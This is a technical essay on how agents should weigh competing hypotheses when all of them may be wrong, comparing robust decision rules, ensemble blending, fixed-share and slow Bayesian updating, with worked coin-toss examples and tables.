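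An agent that declines the bet for protection gives up an average of 1 per flip if the 60 percent hypothesis is right, and 4 if the true chance of heads is 40 percent. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that too much attention to bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary conditions. They also reject the idea that uncertainty always favours doing nothing, because waiting can lead to large losses.

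### Letting the record set the level of caution

A constant of 20 may be sensible for one agent and far too cautious for another. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the record determine it. The agent updates its weights by Bayes' theorem in the usual way. To evaluate an act, it works out the penalised worst case separately for each model and averages the results using the posterior weights. The constant θ is 1/λ, where λ is the agent's concern for misspecification:

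λ = (L_best listed − L_best fit) / (c × n).

Here L_best listed is the total log loss of the listed model that has predicted best, and L_best fit is the total log loss of the distribution that fits the record best, whether or not it is on the list. The number of observations is n, and c is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent reacts.

After 100 flips with 40 heads, the 60 percent hypothesis is about 8.1 nats behind the best-fitting hypothesis, a 40 percent chance of heads. The gap is about 0.081 nats per flip and will stay near that if the coin keeps landing heads 40 percent of the time, so the agent stays cautious. If 60 of the 100 flips had been heads, the gap would have been zero and the agent would have maximised expected utility.

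In a previous version of the paper, Lanzani notes that some earlier economists also let the constant change over time, but not in response to how well the models fit the data. Others kept it fixed and based its value on how often a statistical test would confuse the reference model with the worst case. That error rate is a useful check on whether a fear is reasonable. An agent could easily mistake a 76 percent coin for a 60 percent one after ten flips, but usually not after a hundred. A long record that fits the 60 percent hypothesis therefore makes a fear of 76 percent harder to defend.

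Lanzani uses a different coin to show what goes wrong without such concern. The coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and one with a 40 percent chance. Before each flip, the agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails, or stay out. The 40 percent model is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so Bayesian updating converges on it. The agent then bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per flip, although it could have stayed out and lost nothing.

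The table compares this result with what the other rules would do in the long run.

| Rule | Choice | Average payoff per flip |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with Bayesian weights | Tails | −0.2 |
| 10 percent share for the 90 percent model | Tails | −0.2 |
| 30 percent share for the 90 percent model | Heads | 0.2 |
| Stacking | Heads | 0.2 |
| Maxmin over the two models | Stay out | 0 |
| Minimax regret over the two models | Heads | 0.2 |
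| Lanzani's rule with c below 0.2 | Stay out | 0 |

An agent using Lanzani's rule avoids the loss but misses the profit, because its beliefs still favour the 40 percent model, which gives no reason to bet on heads. Stacking earns the profit because the true probability lies between those of the two models. A guaranteed share earns it only if the share is above 20 percent, a threshold the agent cannot know in advance. Minimax regret earns it by luck, since it does not use the record and would also bet on heads if the 40 percent model were right.

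Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff will be at least close to the most it could guarantee against every possible outcome. When one of its models is nearly right, the agent will do nearly as well as it could. The proof requires a continuity condition and requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does. The right value of c differs between problems. The guarantee is also only as good as the safest available act. Without the option to stay out, either bet on the coin could lose 1 on every flip, so the guarantee would be worthless.

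Another weakness is that λ measures how badly the models fit but not in which direction they are wrong. The earlier bet wins 10 on tails and loses 5 on heads, with a true chance of heads of 40 percent. If c is about 1.6, the misfit of 0.081 nats per flip produces a constant of 20, and the agent declines a bet that would earn an average of 4 per flip. The agent's concern grew because the leading hypothesis underestimated the chance of tails, but that error is a reason to take the bet.

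### What the agent ends up doing

If the models correctly describe the results of the act the agent settles on, its concern about misspecification fades, and it maximises expected utility given beliefs that match what it sees. Otherwise, its long-run behaviour depends on how it judges the models' failures.

A lenient agent blames too much of the misfit on chance. Its concern fades even though the models keep failing, and if its behaviour settles down, it acts on the closest model, like the Bayesian who bets on tails. A demanding agent overreacts, for example by dividing the total gap in log loss by the square root of the number of observations. With a gap of 0.081 nats per flip, the result is 0.81 after 100 flips and 8.1 after 10,000, and it keeps growing. If this agent's behaviour settles down, it chooses the act with the best worst case over every distribution its models have not ruled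 out. Lanzani compares this overreaction to the "law of small numbers", the mistaken belief that short records should closely match long-run frequencies. Dividing by the number of observations avoids both extremes, because the agent's concern then settles at a level that reflects how wrong the best model is.

An agent that uses this intermediate rule may never settle on one act. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank whose models miss the fact that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While the bank follows a conservative policy, its models predict well and its concern falls, so the aggressive policy starts to look attractive. Once the bank switches, inflation varies more than its models predicted, its concern rises, and it becomes conservative again. When c is small enough, neither policy is stable. Lanzani suggests that this could help explain the cycles observed in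 monetary policy.

Caution can lead someone with a mistaken model to a better action without changing the model. In one of Lanzani's examples, a worker can earn 1 unit of income, or earn 2 with extra effort that costs 0.4. The average tax rate is 25 percent on the lower income and 50 percent on the higher one, so the worker is left with 0.75 or 0.6 after tax and effort. A worker who earns 2 pays half of it in tax and wrongly assumes that the same rate would apply to an income of 1. Earning 1 would then seem to leave only 0.5, so the worker keeps making the extra effort. A worker who notices that the tax bills do not fit this model has a reason to earn less, because uncertainty about the bill grows with income. Lanzani cites a study in which about 40 percent of people held beliefs that matched this simplified view of tax, but 20 percent fewer acted on it. The same data could also mean that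 everyone holds the belief and responds to it weakly.

Caution can also make a mistake worse. A buyer who overlooks that sellers with better goods ask for higher prices will bid too low, because a higher bid would tend to bring in better goods. When prices and quality turn out to be related in a way the buyer's model did not predict, the buyer trusts the model less. A bid of zero then becomes more attractive because its payoff is certain, and the buyer may leave the market altogether. Caution helped the worker, whose error had led to too much exposure to the tax system, but it hurts the buyer, who was already trading too little.

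## When a hypothesis that predicts worse still improves the whole

Hedging in the choice of action can limit the damage from a mistaken hypothesis, but it does not improve the agent's forecasts. Guaranteeing minority hypotheses a share of influence might, if a hypothesis with a worse record can improve the combined forecast. The argument for guaranteed shares assumes this in premise 5, but it depends on how the hypotheses are wrong. If they all err in the same direction, giving influence to a worse one makes the forecasts worse.

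### The span condition

Suppose two hypotheses about a new coin give heads a probability of 40 and 70 percent. A blend of them can match any probability in between. If the true chance of heads is 50 percent, some blend predicts better than either hypothesis. No blend can improve on the first hypothesis if the true chance is 40 percent or less, or on the second if it is 70 percent or more. The span condition is therefore that the truth lies within the span of the hypotheses but is not one of them.

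Massari, who uses this coin in his defence of slow updating, requires only that the closest blend have a lower KL divergence from the truth than the closest single hypothesis. For a coin, this is equivalent to the condition above. With more than two outcomes it is slightly more general, because a blend can be closer to the truth than every single hypothesis without matching it, as in the simulation where the true mean was 3.4 and the hypotheses had whole-number means. Massari also notes that only long-run frequencies matter here. A coin whose flips depend on earlier flips still meets the condition if half its flips are heads in the long run.

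Suppose the agent keeps 10 percent of the weight on the 70 percent hypothesis, so it assigns heads a probability of 43 percent. The table gives the expected extra log loss per toss, in nats.

| True chance of heads | 40 percent hypothesis alone | Blend with a 10 percent share for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.0204 | 0.0099 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 0.0018 |
| 20 percent | 0.0915 | 0.1181 |

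The 40 percent hypothesis predicts better than its rival in every row. In the first row it is too low and the rival is too high, so guaranteeing the rival a share cuts the extra loss by about half. In the last row both are too high, and the share adds to the error. Both hypotheses are false in these two rows, so an agent that knows only that all its hypotheses are false cannot tell whether a guaranteed share will help.

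Even within the span, a share can be too large. If the true chance is 41 percent, giving the worse hypothesis a very small share would help, but 10 percent is too much. A 10 percent share for whichever hypothesis is worse reduces the loss only if the true chance is between about 41.5 and 68.5 percent. If every true chance from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely, that share would help 27 percent of the time but increase the expected loss overall.

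Blending is more likely to help when the hypotheses are further apart. Blends of a 10 percent and a 90 percent hypothesis cover four fifths of the range from 0 to 100 percent. But if the list already includes every blend of its members, blending adds nothing. Massari expects the condition to hold in portfolio selection, where researchers average over a finite set of models of stock returns. He points out that simpler, more robust methods have often beaten Bayesian ones there. This evidence is indirect, since Bayesian methods could also lose because investors have too little data to estimate the models well.

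### Averaging beats the typical forecast, but not always the best

A similar result holds for forecasts of a number, such as a temperature or a price. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are averaged. They showed that

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread,

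where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average.

To derive this, let y be the truth, f one of the forecasts and m the weighted average of all of them. The error of a forecast is f − y = (f − m) + (m − y), and its square is (f − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(f − m)(m − y). When we average over the forecasts using the same weights, the last term disappears because deviations from an average cancel out. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of m.

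The table applies the formula to two pairs of forecasts with equal weights, when the truth is 10.

| Forecasts | Squared errors | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 and 14 | 4 and 16 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The spread is never negative, so the average is always at least as accurate as the typical forecast. The average beats the best forecast only in the first row, where one forecast is too low and the other is too high. The individual squared errors are the same in both rows, so an agent that records only the size of each forecaster's errors can't tell a useful minority from a harmful one.

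Over many forecasts, a worse forecaster can improve the average without erring in the opposite direction from the better one every time. Suppose both forecasters' errors average zero, with a typical size of 2 for the better forecaster and 4 for the worse. Giving the worse forecaster a small enough share of the average reduces the mean squared error if the correlation between their errors is below one half, the ratio of the two sizes. If the errors are independent, a 10 percent share reduces the mean squared error from 4 to 3.4, and the best share, 20 percent, reduces it to 3.2. Equal weights increase it to 5. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member of an ensemble can be so inaccurate, or so similar to the others, that its best weight is zero.

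Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite this formula as the reason all ensembles work. It applies only to squared error and an arithmetic average. They derive similar formulas for other measures of error, each with its own way of combining predictions. For log loss, the matching method is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescale, which differs from the blends used here.

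An ordinary blend does have a weaker guarantee. Under log loss, its loss never exceeds the weighted average of the hypotheses' losses. When the coin's true chance of heads is 20 percent, that average is 0.1358 nats above the minimum possible loss, and the blend's loss is 0.1181 nats above the minimum. The blend still has a higher loss than the 40 percent hypothesis, which is 0.0915 nats above the minimum.

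Protecting a hypothesis just because it is unusual would also be a mistake. If we replace the forecasts of 8 and 14 with 8 and 30, the spread grows from 9 to 121, but the squared error of the average grows from 1 to 81. Krogh and Vedelsby want the members of an ensemble to disagree as much as possible, provided that this does not make them individually less accurate. Wood and colleagues reject the aim of maximising diversity, because greater disagreement usually has to be weighed against larger individual errors. They find that when predictions are simply right or wrong, the effect of disagreement also depends on what the right answers are.

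### Different weights for different subjects

A hypothesis with a poor overall record can also be useful because it predicts well on one subject. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives each hypothesis a single weight, so bad predictions about one subject reduce the hypothesis's influence on every subject.

Critch's scheme for parties with different beliefs has the same feature. A commenter on *Complete Class* asked Demski whether the system could learn to trust a party in some circumstances but not others. He replied that parties in the formalism win or lose points across all subjects, but that allowing for such differences seems prudent in practice. The commenter also suggested that the other parties could learn whom to trust on each subject and adopt that party's predictions. People may be able to do this, but two fixed hypotheses inside an agent cannot learn from each other.

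Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, each covering both rainfall and wheat prices. The first always assigns a probability of 90 percent to the actual rainfall outcome and 50 percent to the actual price outcome. The second always assigns 50 percent to the rainfall outcome and 80 percent to the price outcome. After 100 predictions on each subject, the Bayesian odds favour the first hypothesis by about 130,000 to 1. The agent then relies on it for wheat prices too, although it has predicted them no better than a coin toss.

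The table compares the remedies by their log loss per prediction, in nats.

| Rule | Rainfall | Wheat prices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis alone | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.799 |
| 10 percent share for the second on both subjects | 0.151 | 0.635 | 0.786 |
| Stacking with one set of weights | 0.244 | 0.532 | 0.776 |
| Best hypothesis on each subject | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.329 |

A guaranteed share improves price predictions a little but loses most of that gain on rainfall. Stacking with one set of weights does only slightly better. Separate weights for each subject let the agent use each hypothesis where it predicts well.

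The agent can learn these weights by running Bayesian updating separately on each subject. With two hypotheses that start with equal weight, it finishes at most 0.69 nats behind the better one on each subject, or 1.39 nats in total. It saves 0.47 nats on every wheat prediction, so the savings soon exceed that total. The bound grows with the number of subjects. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, it is 4.6 nats for one subject and 46 for ten.

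Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, warn that separate weights are noisy when some subjects have few observations. The more finely the agent divides its subjects, the more likely a poor hypothesis is to look good on one of them by luck. Someone who guesses at random on five yes-or-no questions in each of 20 subjects has a 47 percent chance of getting all five right in at least one subject.

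Hierarchical stacking therefore gives each model an average weight across subjects and lets its weight on each subject differ from that average. It estimates from the data how much the weights should vary. The result is close to ordinary stacking, with one set of weights, when the estimated variation is small, and close to stacking each subject separately when it is large. The weights for a subject with few observations stay near the average unless the data there are very clear.

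Researchers can also build in knowledge of which subjects are alike. In forecasting a US presidential election, Yao and colleagues expected demographically similar states to need similar weights. Building in this assumption helps stabilise the weights in states with little data.

When the agent has a reasonable record on each subject, these weights are better than a guaranteed share because they give a hypothesis influence only where its record justifies it. On a new subject, the agent has to use the average weights, which may give almost no influence to a hypothesis that would have predicted well.

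### When accurate predictions lead to worse actions

The most accurate hypothesis may still lead to worse actions than a less accurate one. In Lanzani's coin example, the closest model led the agent to bet on the wrong side. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, study the problem with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. An agent earns a dollar for each correct guess. One of its two models gives heads a probability of 45 percent, and the other gives 90 percent.

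The 45 percent model has a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the truth, against 0.15 for the 90 percent model, so Bayesian updating settles on it. The agent then guesses tails and earns an average of 30 cents per toss. If it had settled on the less accurate 90 percent model, it would have guessed heads and earned 70 cents, as much as someone who knew the true probability.

A guaranteed share can correct this if it exceeds one ninth. With 10 percent of the weight on the 90 percent model, the agent gives heads a probability of 49.5 percent and still guesses tails. With 12 percent, the probability is 50.4 percent and the agent guesses heads. As with Lanzani's coin, the agent cannot know the required share in advance.

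Massari and Newton propose that the agent instead update its weights using payoffs. For each model, the agent finds the action that would be best if the model were true. After each toss, it multiplies the model's weight by e raised to the payoff of that action, then rescales the weights. In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 percent model by e, about 2.7, and each tail divides them by e. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds are e^40, or more than 10^17 to 1, in favour of that model, whereas the Bayesian odds are about 14 to 1 against it. Massari and Newton prove that their rule settles on the models whose recommended actions have the highest true payoff.

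This rule works only if the agent knows what it would have earned by following each model. That is easy when it guesses coin tosses, because the outcome reveals the payoff of both guesses. The rule also selects a model for one particular decision. Suppose the agent settles on the 90 percent model and someone offers it a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 4 on tails. Under that model the bet has an expected gain of 0.5, but its true expectation is a loss of 0.5. Under the discarded 45 percent model, the agent would have declined. An agent that faces many kinds of decision would have to keep separate weights for them, or make some decisions using beliefs that suit others.

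Predictive accuracy and payoff rank predictions the same way when payoffs are logarithmic and the agent can divide its money freely between outcomes. The agent then bets in proportion to its probabilities, as in the Kelly rule, so its expected payoff is its expected log loss with the sign reversed. Accuracy and payoff can rank predictions differently when small differences in probability don't affect the choice. For example, a guess of heads or tails depends only on whether the probability of heads is above one half.

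The difference can be more serious when the agent's actions determine what it observes. Massari and Newton discuss an example from a 2016 paper by Esponda and Pouzo, in which a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 for its product. On average, it would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. All the monopolist's models underestimate how strongly demand responds to price. If it always charges 2, it comes to believe a model that correctly predicts sales of 34 at that price but wrongly predicts sales of 10 at the high price. Under this model, charging 10 would bring in 100, so the monopolist wants to raise its price. If it always charges 10, it comes to believe models under which 2 is better. The only equilibrium for a Bayesian is to charge 2 about 35 times out of 36, and 10 the rest of the time.

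A model can therefore be excellent at predicting the data that the agent's own actions produce and still recommend the wrong action. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the theory of learning from such data. A discarded model might have recommended the right price, but giving every discarded model a share would not reveal which one. The monopolist would learn more by trying both prices and comparing its revenue.

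### What an agent can check

Before it sees any outcomes, an agent can check whether the hypotheses' predictions differ, since blending identical predictions changes nothing. It can also check whether the same action is best under every hypothesis, in which case moving weight between them will not affect what the agent does.

Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the average squared error of numerical forecasts can never be less than their spread, which the agent can measure without knowing the truth. But a small spread does not guarantee a small error. The forecasts of 12 and 14 have a spread of only 1, but their average squared error is 10.

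Once the agent has a record of observations, it can test whether a minority hypothesis would have improved the blend. For each observation, it divides the probability the minority hypothesis gave to what happened by the probability the leading hypothesis gave. It then averages these ratios. Moving a small weight s from the leading hypothesis to the minority hypothesis reduces the log loss on each observation by about s × (ratio − 1), so a small enough share would have reduced the total loss if the average ratio is above 1, and no share would have if it is 1 or less.

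For the coin with hypotheses of 40 and 70 percent, the ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 after a head and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 after a tail. For the three cases in the earlier table, the average over 100 tosses is 1.125 with 50 heads, 1 with 40 and 0.75 with 20. Bayesian updating multiplies the ratios instead of averaging them. With 50 heads, the product is about 0.0013, so the odds against the 70 percent hypothesis are roughly 800 to 1, even though giving it some weight would improve the forecasts.

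An agent with a long enough record can therefore choose a suitable weight and hardly needs a guarantee, but the test is unreliable when the record is short. Even after 100 tosses, an average of 1.125 is only about two standard errors above 1.

The agent should also look for differences between subjects. Yao and colleagues suggest plotting the difference between two models' log scores on each observation against the conditions in which it was made. If one model scores better in some conditions and worse in others, the weights should probably vary with those conditions. Yao adds that this can help researchers build a better model by showing where each existing one works.

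If the record is too short for any of these checks, the agent can collect observations where its hypotheses disagree most. Krogh and Vedelsby tried this with five neural networks learning a simple function of one variable. At each step, they generated 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most to the training data. Over 40 runs, the networks made smaller errors than when new examples were chosen at random, and the results varied less from run to run. Like blending, this method does not help where all the hypotheses make the same mistake, because they do not disagree there.

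## What a guaranteed share costs, and how the updating rule changes the cost

An agent with a short record often can't tell whether a minority hypothesis will improve its forecasts. If it guarantees the hypothesis a share of the weight anyway, it gives up some accuracy on every forecast, including those made long after the record has settled the question. The size of the loss depends on the size of the share and on how the agent updates its weights.

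### The price of a fixed share

Suppose an agent gives its best predictor a weight of 1 − s and divides the remaining share s among the other hypotheses. The blended prediction then gives each outcome at least 1 − s times the probability that the best predictor gave it, so its log loss on each observation is at most −ln(1 − s) higher than the best predictor's.

With 100 hypotheses and a guaranteed share of 0.5 percent each, the 99 losing hypotheses together hold 49.5 percent, and the bound is 0.68 nats. The agent could lose that much on every observation indefinitely. With equal starting weights, the Bayesian bound is 4.6 nats in total, and the loss under the guarantee could exceed that within seven observations.

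The loss reaches the bound only if the other predictors give zero probability to what happens. Suppose instead that the best predictor always gives 90 percent to the actual outcome and the others always give it 50 percent. The blend gives it 70.2 percent, so the guarantee adds 0.25 nats of loss per observation, and the total passes 4.6 nats after 19 observations.

Small shares add much less loss. In the previous section's coin example, with hypotheses of 40 and 70 percent, suppose the 40 percent hypothesis is true. Keeping the 70 percent hypothesis at a weight of 10 percent adds 0.0018 nats of loss per toss, or about 1,850 nats over a million tosses. Keeping it at 1 percent adds only about 19 nats over the same number of tosses, because the added loss is roughly proportional to the square of the share. But if the true chance of heads is 50 percent, a 1 percent share removes only 6 percent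 of the leading hypothesis's extra loss, while a 10 percent share removes about half.

A small share is more useful as insurance against a single disastrous forecast. If the leading hypothesis gives an event a one-in-a-billion chance and the event happens, its log loss is 20.7 nats. If a minority hypothesis with a 1 percent share gave the event a 50 percent chance, the combined forecast's loss is 5.3 nats.

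### When the best predictor changes

A guaranteed share is also useful when the hypothesis that predicts best may change over time. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, give several reasons why it might. The process itself may change, or the predictors may learn from their mistakes at different speeds. For example, a flexible model may need more data than a simple one and predict less well at first.

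Suppose our coin lands heads 40 percent of the time for 1,000 tosses and 70 percent of the time after that. With 400 heads in the first 1,000 tosses, the logarithm of the Bayesian odds against the 70 percent hypothesis reaches 192. Each later toss reduces it by 0.184 on average, so the odds take about 1,045 tosses to return to even. If the 70 percent hypothesis has a guaranteed share of 1 percent, the odds against it never exceed 99 to 1 and return to even in about 25 tosses.

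The standard way to provide such a share is the fixed-share rule, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After each observation, the agent first updates its weights by Bayes' theorem. It then takes the same fraction r of every hypothesis's weight and divides the proceeds equally among all N hypotheses:

new weight = (1 − r) × posterior weight + r/N.

With N hypotheses, no weight can fall below r/N. If there are two hypotheses and r is 2 percent, each keeps at least 1 percent. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating when r is zero and a blend with fixed equal weights when r is one.

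Koolen and de Rooij describe the rule as Bayesian updating with a different prior, although it looks like a departure from Bayes' theorem. Each of the agent's hypotheses is now a sequence that specifies which original hypothesis to follow at every step. After each observation, the prior gives a probability of 1 − r to keeping the current hypothesis and a probability of r to drawing one at random. An agent would therefore choose a guaranteed share if it expected the best predictor to change from time to time.

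This interpretation also lets us calculate a bound on the agent's loss. Herbster and Warmuth compare the agent with the best partition, which divides the record into segments and uses the best hypothesis in each. In our example, it uses the 40 percent hypothesis for the first 1,000 tosses and the 70 percent hypothesis for the next 1,000. With r = 2 percent, the prior probability of that sequence of hypotheses is 0.5 × 0.99^1998 × 0.01. The negative natural logarithm of this probability is 25.4, so the agent's total log loss is at most 25.4 nats above that of the best partition.

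The table assumes 400 heads in the first 1,000 tosses and 700 in the next 1,000.

| Guaranteed share of each hypothesis | Tosses to return to even odds | Log loss above the best partition (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bayesian updating) | 1,045 | 184.5 |
| 0.05 percent | 41 | at most 9.3 |
| 1 percent | 25 | at most 25.4 |
| 10 percent | 12 | at most 213.5 |

The real loss in the last row would be much lower than the bound, because both hypotheses give every outcome a reasonable probability. Still, the table shows that a very small share provides most of the protection. The best fixed blend, which gives each hypothesis half the weight, has a loss 92 nats higher than the best partition. A 1 percent share with moving weights therefore beats the best weights that stacking could have chosen using the whole record.

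### Choosing the size of the share

Koolen and de Rooij identify two drawbacks of the fixed-share rule. The agent must choose r in advance, and a poor choice adds a loss that grows in proportion to the length of the record. The rule also keeps adding loss as the record gets longer, even if the best predictor changes only once or never.

They recommend letting r fall over time. Suppose each of our two hypotheses has a guaranteed share of 1/(t + 1) after toss t. Over the 2,000 tosses in the table, the agent's loss is at most 15.2 nats above that of the best partition, even if the agent knows nothing about the change beforehand. If the coin never changes, the bound is 14.5 nats after a million tosses, compared with about 10,000 for a constant share of 1 percent. By then the guaranteed share is only one in a million, but the odds would still return to even about 75 tosses after a change. An agent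 that mainly wants to guard against change can therefore do well with a share that shrinks towards zero.

The agent can also learn the rate from the data. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that this adds only as much loss as estimating the bias of a coin, although the memory required grows with the length of the record. The original rule needs a finite list of hypotheses, but *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends the approach to infinite lists.

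These results support guaranteed shares in a situation the span condition does not describe. Each hypothesis is exactly right for half of the record, and the agent's only mistake is to assume that one of them is right throughout. If the best predictor never changes, a guaranteed share does not provide this benefit.

### Slow updating

Slow updating keeps several hypotheses in play without a guaranteed minimum. At each step, the agent moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

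new weights = (1 − a) × old weights + a × Bayesian posterior,

where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and smaller values mean slower updating. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the hypotheses of 40 and 70 percent, and the coin lands heads. Bayesian updating raises the weight of the 70 percent hypothesis to 63.6 percent. Slow updating with a = 0.2 raises it to 52.7 percent.

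Economists usually regard this kind of under-reaction as a bias, and experiments have often found it. Massari argues that it is a sensible response to misspecification. His proof uses another way of describing the rule. Imagine that every hypothesis partly defers to the blend, so that its new prediction is

(1 − a) × the blend's prediction + a × its own prediction.

Ordinary Bayesian updating over these deferring hypotheses produces exactly the same weights as slow updating over the original ones. In betting terms, each hypothesis is like a bettor who stakes only a fraction a of the full Kelly amount, and so loses less when wrong. Setting a = 0.5 gives the half-Kelly rule.

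We can now work out how much slow updating can cost. Let L be the agent's total log loss, L_h the total for hypothesis h, and L′_h the total for the version of h that defers. If h starts with weight w, the usual Bayesian bound gives

L ≤ L′_h + ln(1/w).

The deferring version is itself a blend, and under log loss a blend never does worse than the weighted average of its parts:

L′_h ≤ (1 − a)L + aL_h.

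Substituting the second inequality into the first and rearranging gives

L ≤ L_h + (1/a) ln(1/w).

A Bayesian agent never has a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis. Slow updating therefore loses at most (1/a) ln(1/w) more in total than Bayesian updating, where w is the smallest prior weight on the list. This bound holds for every sequence, whatever its length. With a = 0.2, it is 3.5 nats for two equally weighted hypotheses and 23 nats for 100.

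### When slow updating wins

The possible gain has no such limit. Massari proves that slow updating beats Bayesian updating by an ever-growing amount if his version of the span condition is met and *a* is small enough.

In his coin example, the true chance of heads is 50 percent, and Bayesian updating settles on the 40 percent hypothesis. Suppose slow updating has also moved nearly all its weight to that hypothesis. With a = 0.2, the deferring version of the 70 percent hypothesis then gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 46 percent. This is closer to the truth than 40 percent, so the 70 percent hypothesis starts to gain weight. If it gains too much, the blend rises above 50 percent and the 40 percent hypothesis gains weight instead. The weights never settle, but the blend is close to 50 percent most of the time.

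If a is too large, the deferring version overshoots. With a = 2/3, it gives heads a probability of 60 percent when the other hypothesis has nearly all the weight. That is as far above the true chance of 50 percent as 40 percent is below it, so 2/3 is the threshold. The threshold depends on the true chance, which the agent doesn't know. If the true chance were 41 percent, the threshold would be about 7 percent. But an agent whose a is too high still does about as well as a Bayesian one, since the bound on its extra loss applies whatever the true chance is.

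Massari expresses these results in terms of wealth. In a complete market with equally patient traders, a slow updater never loses everything to a Bayesian who has the same hypotheses. When the two conditions also hold, the Bayesian eventually loses everything to the slow updater.

An agent that departs from Bayes' rule may make plans it later wants to change, and other traders could exploit this. Massari avoids the problem by assuming that the agent anticipates its own slow updating when it plans. Its beliefs about whole sequences are then consistent and match those of a Bayesian whose list contains the deferring hypotheses. Slow updating, like the fixed-share rule, therefore amounts to Bayesian updating on a different list of hypotheses.

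### A fixed share and slow updating compared

The next table gives the expected extra log loss over a million tosses, compared with knowing the true chance of heads. The entry for slow updating at 50 percent is approximate.

| Rule | True chance 40 percent | True chance 50 percent | True chance 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | at most 0.7 | 20,400 | 91,500 |
| 70 percent hypothesis held at a weight of 10 percent | 1,850 | 9,900 | 118,100 |
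| Slow updating, a = 0.2 | at most 3.5 | about 4,000 | 91,500 |

When the 40 percent hypothesis is true, the total loss from the fixed share grows with every toss, while the loss from slow updating stops growing. Massari proves that the slow updater's forecasts then converge to the truth, as a Bayesian's do. When the truth lies between the two hypotheses, slow updating gains more than the fixed share because its weights can move towards the best blend. When both hypotheses err in the same direction, only the fixed share adds to the error. This is a serious problem for premise 5 of the argument for guaranteed shares, because an agent can get the benefit of blending without guaranteeing any hypothesis a share.

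However, slow updating does not guarantee any hypothesis a minimum weight. If the 40 percent hypothesis is true, the weight of the 70 percent hypothesis still falls towards zero, though much more slowly than under Bayes' rule. This matters if the coin later changes, for example if it lands heads 40 percent of the time for 100,000 tosses and 70 percent of the time after that. After the change, a Bayesian agent needs about 104,500 tosses to return to even odds. A slow updater with a = 0.2 needs about 11,000, and an agent that guarantees each hypothesis 1 percent needs about 25. A guaranteed share therefore protects hypotheses that may become useful later, in addition to those that slow updating protects because they would improve the blend now.

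An agent that fears both problems would want a rule that handles both. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, describe slow updating as equivalent to the algorithm in *Soft-Bayes*. That algorithm was designed to be fast, tolerate incompetent experts, and match the fixed-share rule's guarantees when the best expert changes. According to *Soft-Bayes*, no existing method did all of this.

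### Traders who partly defer to prices

Slow updating also describes a market where traders take some account of each other's views. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, each trader's belief is (1 − a) × the market consensus + a × their own fixed opinion. The consensus is the average of the traders' beliefs, with more weight on richer traders. If traders have logarithmic utility and total resources are constant, prices reveal this consensus, and it moves exactly as a slow updater's forecast does.

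Suppose a pessimistic trader thinks an event has a 40 percent chance, an optimistic trader thinks it has a 70 percent chance, and the true chance is 50 percent. If both ignore the consensus, the pessimist ends up with all the wealth and prices imply a chance of 40 percent. If both have a = 0.2, neither can take over. When the optimist becomes rich, the consensus becomes too high. The pessimist's belief is now a mixture of the two views and is closer to the truth, so the pessimist begins to win. Prices end up more accurate than the best trader would be alone.

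This can happen without the traders guaranteeing each other anything, but they must have opposite biases, and the more accurate one must also defer to the consensus. If the 40 percent trader ignores the consensus, prices are no more accurate than that trader, however much the other defers. With more than two traders, the most accurate one can ignore the consensus as long as at least two others with opposite biases give it enough weight. Inside an agent, the updating rule imposes this deference on every hypothesis, including the leading one.

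If traders with opposite biases rely almost entirely on the consensus, it becomes almost exactly right. In simulations with a = 0.001, it stayed in a narrow range around the true probability. But traders can't rely on it entirely, because if everyone believed only the consensus, nothing would determine what it was. In more general economies where traders read the consensus from prices, prices tend to be more accurate when traders are more cautious about risk.

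### The slow start

The smaller a is, the more accurate a slow updater eventually becomes when the truth is within the span, but the longer it takes to get there. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the bound on its extra loss is 3.5 nats when a is 0.2 and 693 nats when a is 0.001. On the 50 percent coin, a perfect forecaster loses 0.02 fewer nats per toss than a Bayesian. An agent that had actually lost 693 nats at the start would need about 34,000 tosses to recover that loss, even if it then forecast perfectly.

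Bottazzi and Giachini (2022), in *Strategically biased learning in market interactions*, measured how this slow start affects traders. They simulated pairs of traders who each gave equal initial weight to two hypotheses, 30 and 80 percent, and so started with a forecast of 55 percent. Very slow updating reduced a trader's average realised utility when the true chance was 35 or 75 percent, but slow updating helped when it was 50 percent.

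We can see why by comparing the starting forecast with the hypothesis on which a Bayesian settles.

| True chance | Extra log loss of the starting forecast | Extra log loss of the closest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| 50 percent | 0.005 | 0.087 |
| 75 percent | 0.086 | 0.007 |

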